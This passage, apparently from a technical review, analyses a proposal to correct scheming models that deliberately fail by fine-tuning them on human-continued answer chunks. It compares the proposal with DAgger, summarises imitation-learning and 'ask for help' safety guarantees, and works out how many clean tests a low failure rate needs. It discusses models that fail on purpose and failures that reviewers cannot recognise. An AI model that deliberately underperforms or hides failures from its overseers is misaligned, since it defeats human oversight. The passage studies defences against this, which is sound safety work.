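| 100 | 20 | 21,000 | 10.5 | 19,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 41,000 | 20.5 | 39,000 |

The estimate holds here for 200-word chunks but not for 100-word ones. It also depends on the answer's length. With 200-word chunks, the multiple stays below 10 for answers of up to 3,600 words but is 25.5 at 10,000 words.

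People need much less time if they can write the next chunk without finishing the answer. They then write only 2,000 words in total, and most of the extra work is reading. If they write 20 words a minute and read 200, an ordinary answer takes 100 minutes, one written in 200-word chunks takes 145, and one written in 50-word chunks takes 295. A travel guide might come close to these figures, but a mathematical proof probably would not, because nobody can write its second paragraph sensibly without knowing how it ends.

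The scale of the project matters more than either multiple. In the post's example, people answer 5 million tasks in full and continue the model's answers to another 5 million. If a full answer takes 2,000 words and each task in the second half takes 5.5 times as many, they would write 65 billion words, or about 27,000 years of full-time work at 20 words a minute. The post uses a billion tasks as an illustration, but its low failure rate depends on that scale, because a few failures among 10,000 training tasks would be a rate of a few in 10,000.

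### The discussion with a commenter

A commenter asked how the proposal differs from DAgger. The first reply was that DAgger only corrects errors that people can recognise, whereas the proposal aims for stronger guarantees. The commenter pointed out that DAgger has formal bounds on how errors accumulate. The post's author then agreed that the method is a slight variation on DAgger, and edited the post to say that both of its techniques were already known. Their use against deliberate failures is new. The commenter still thought the danger came from ordinary distribution shift, while the author thought this shift would be catastrophic only in combination with a model that fails on purpose.

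The commenter also described k as the number of rollout steps in imitation learning, where a short window saves expert time on long tasks and longer rollouts give stronger guarantees that the policy matches the expert. This confuses two different lengths. In *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, the model always finishes its answer, so the learner rollout length r equals H, and k is the number of words that a person adds. Under the earlier bounds, a longer r strengthens the guarantee, but a longer k weakens it. An engineer who followed the comment might lengthen the chunks to improve the match with the expert and make it worse instead.

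The commenter asked how to choose a length that satisfies both aims and mentioned that researchers had proposed dynamic rollouts, which vary in length. Neither side specified such a scheme. Each chunk could end when the classifier's confidence reaches a limit, but nobody appears to have tested this.

No published experiment appears to have tested the chunked procedure itself, either. The post cites earlier work with password-locked models, which researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. One to four demonstrations of correct behaviour removed most of the deliberate failures in answers of around a hundred tokens. This supports the idea that training can correct frequent failures, but the experiments didn't test chunks, the classifier or a failure rate close to 1 in 10 million. The experiments in which a teacher model continued a student's work were closer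 to the procedure, but they measured average success rather than rare failures.

### An imitator for a world that never resets

The proposal treats each answer as a separate task, so a bad answer does not affect the next one. In many jobs, a mistake can affect later work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a sales representative who writes to possible clients, where nobody can restart a relationship that has gone wrong. Their imitator starts with no information about the person it imitates, the demonstrator, and learns on the job.

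1. List the policies that the demonstrator might be following, and give each a *prior weight*, the initial probability that it is the right one.
2. Each time the demonstrator acts, multiply every policy's weight by the probability it gave to that action. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Rank the policies by weight. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
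4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
5. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose two policies remain. One brakes with probability 70% and steers with probability 30%, and the other brakes with probability 60% and steers with probability 40%. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, steers with probability 30% and asks with probability 10%. If a third policy that always brakes is also kept, the lowest probability for steering becomes zero, and the imitator asks 40% of the time. If the demonstrator's true policy is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action on its own, so it never takes one that the demonstrator would never take.

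Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agency, where the imitator chose restaurant features for three clients and had about half a million possible policies to consider. A client left if the recommendations clearly didn't fit their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Since three eighths of the steps involved a request from a client, it asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

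The theory guarantees that queries become rare, but only eventually. Let θ be the probability of a query at a given step, w the prior weight of the true policy and |A| the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over all time has an expected value of at most

s = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum can stay finite only if θ falls towards zero, but the imitator never has to stop querying. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum would be about 2.6, and the imitator would query about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

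After t steps, the bound on the expected number of queries is t^(2/3)s^(1/3), which is less than one query per step only once t exceeds s. At the travel agency, α was 10⁻¹⁴, so s was about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the policies started with equal weight. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the low number of queries in the experiment, though that result is encouraging.

A larger α would reduce s, but it would also make the imitator more likely to discard the true policy. The chance of ever discarding it is at most α/w, so α has to be well below w. If α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, so a true policy with a tenth of the prior weight gives a bound about 10,000 times as large. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest starting with a period of only demonstrations. If each demonstrated action ruled out half of the remaining policies, ten actions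 could raise the true policy's weight about a thousandfold.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The main result concerns any event that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. At each step, the imitator and the demonstrator together choose an action with at most 1 + θ times the probability that the demonstrator alone would. These factors multiply over a run. Let p be the probability of the event over t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, and q its probability with the imitator, counting only runs in which the true policy is always kept. Then

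q ≤ p × exp((t²s/q)^(1/3)).

The theorem holds however bad the event is, so it does not need to assume that each step costs at most 1. But the exponential is usually enormous, and the bound on q is below 1 only if p is less than exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). In an unusually easy case, with two actions, a prior weight of one half and α = 0.01, s is 120 million. After 1,000 steps, p would have to be below 10 to the power −21,000, which no record of a person's past behaviour could establish.

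The result is much more informative about things the demonstrator would never do than about things they would rarely do. If p = 0, then q is also zero, and the event can happen only if the imitator discards the true policy, which has a probability of at most 2% in this example.

It also depends on two assumptions. The first, called realizability, is that the list contains the demonstrator's exact policy, although no computer model is likely to describe a person perfectly. The second is that the world responds the same way to an action regardless of who chose it. A client who writes differently after learning that a program sent the message would break this assumption.

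### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the weighted list with a measure of how similar two situations are. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a *mentor*, whose action it then takes. It aims to maximise the chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step. Small risks add up over many steps, so the total risk, not just the average per step, has to shrink as T grows.

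This is impossible in general if the learner asks the mentor in only a vanishing share of steps. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, in each of which one of two actions is slightly dangerous. The learner can't use an answer about one section to choose correctly in another. Suppose there are a million steps and 100,000 sections, and the learner asks 10,000 times. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of those, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. In the proof's construction, each has on average a 2.5 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, so the learner has about a 68% chance of causing one overall, while a mentor who knows the right actions has no chance of causing one.

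The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity and the learner can transfer what it knows between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that when the learner copies an action the mentor chose in a different situation, the action is less safe than the mentor's own choice would be by at most L times the distance between the two situations. They call this assumption *local generalization*.

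1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy, ask the mentor at random steps, and reduce the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. Use the weights to propose an action.
2. Find the nearest situation in which the mentor, asked because the situation was unfamiliar, chose the proposed action. If it is further away than a set limit, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The first part limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the second limits the harm of each. For example, a robot surgeon could make a cut that its mentor had approved for a very similar patient, but would ask the mentor about a patient with unusual anatomy. Unlike most engineering gates, this rule comes with a proof that covers the whole period of learning, and it doesn't require the learner to observe the risk.

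Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to tasks with rewards, where an action can have irreversible effects. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so if the learner ruins its position early, the reward it loses later still counts against it. The learner's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor both go to zero as T grows.

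Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of steps with a query and the added risk of catastrophe both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Dimensions n | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

Camera images and text usually take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the guarantee would allow the learner to ask at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Besides this slow rate, it requires perfect measurements of distance, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They expect an initial set of demonstrations would considerably reduce the number of queries.

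The two lines of work make different demands on an engineer.

| | Cohen and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate policies | A weighted list that contains the demonstrator's policy | A class of limited complexity that contains the mentor's policy |
| Basis for asking | Plausible policies disagree | No similar situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action |
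| Expert's behaviour | May be random and depend on the whole past | One fixed action in each situation |
| Environment | Anything that ignores who chose the action | The next state depends only on the current state and action |
| Main guarantee | Events the demonstrator would never cause stay very unlikely | Total reward close to the mentor's |
| Main obstacle | Finding a list that includes a real person's policy | Measuring similarity in many dimensions |

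The chunked proposal doesn't require a weighted list or a measure of distance, but it has no theorem of this kind. Instead, it assumes that the training tasks resemble those in use and that a few actions can't be disastrous. Both lines of work on asking for help drop these assumptions, but they require an expert who is available whenever the learner asks.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a learner with no mentor, which can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but teaches it nothing. Following the policy can cause unlimited harm in unfamiliar situations. The paper proves that a cautious learner can succeed if it meets enough situations close to familiar ones, where it can try the policy at limited risk. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can reliably learn when to act, and the only safe choice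 is to always do nothing. A system that handles rare emergencies could be in this position whenever its expert is unavailable.

### How many clean tests a low failure rate needs

Since no guarantee covers the chunked proposal, an engineer would have to test its failure rate. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test:

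(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Answers without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Confirming the post's conjectured rate of 1 in 10 million would therefore take about 30 million clean answers, three times the number of tasks in its training quota. At one minute per answer, reviewers would need about 250 years of full-time work. The model would probably pass only if its failure rate were well below the conjectured one. At exactly 1 in 10 million, the test would contain three failures on average and no failures only 5% of the time. At 1 in 100 million, it would contain no failures about 74% of the time. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n, and the engineer would then need about 47 million answers in total to reach the same conclusion.

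The formula requires independent answers. If the 30 million prompts were 1,000 close variants of each of 30,000 tasks, and the variants always succeeded or failed together, the test would count as only 30,000 answers, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 10,000. Splitting each answer into chunks doesn't multiply the number of independent tests, because the chunks share a task and earlier text. The test tasks must also come from the same mixture as the tasks in use, or the limit applies to a different failure rate.

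Reviewers must also recognise failures when they see them. If they miss half of the failures at random, the limit doubles to 6/n and the test needs 60 million answers. If they can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, the test can't put an upper limit on its rate, however many answers they check. This is a particular problem for the chunked proposal, whose main attraction was that people wouldn't have to recognise such failures. An engineer can plant known failures among the test answers to measure how many the reviewers catch, but this only covers the kinds of failure somebody has thought to plant.
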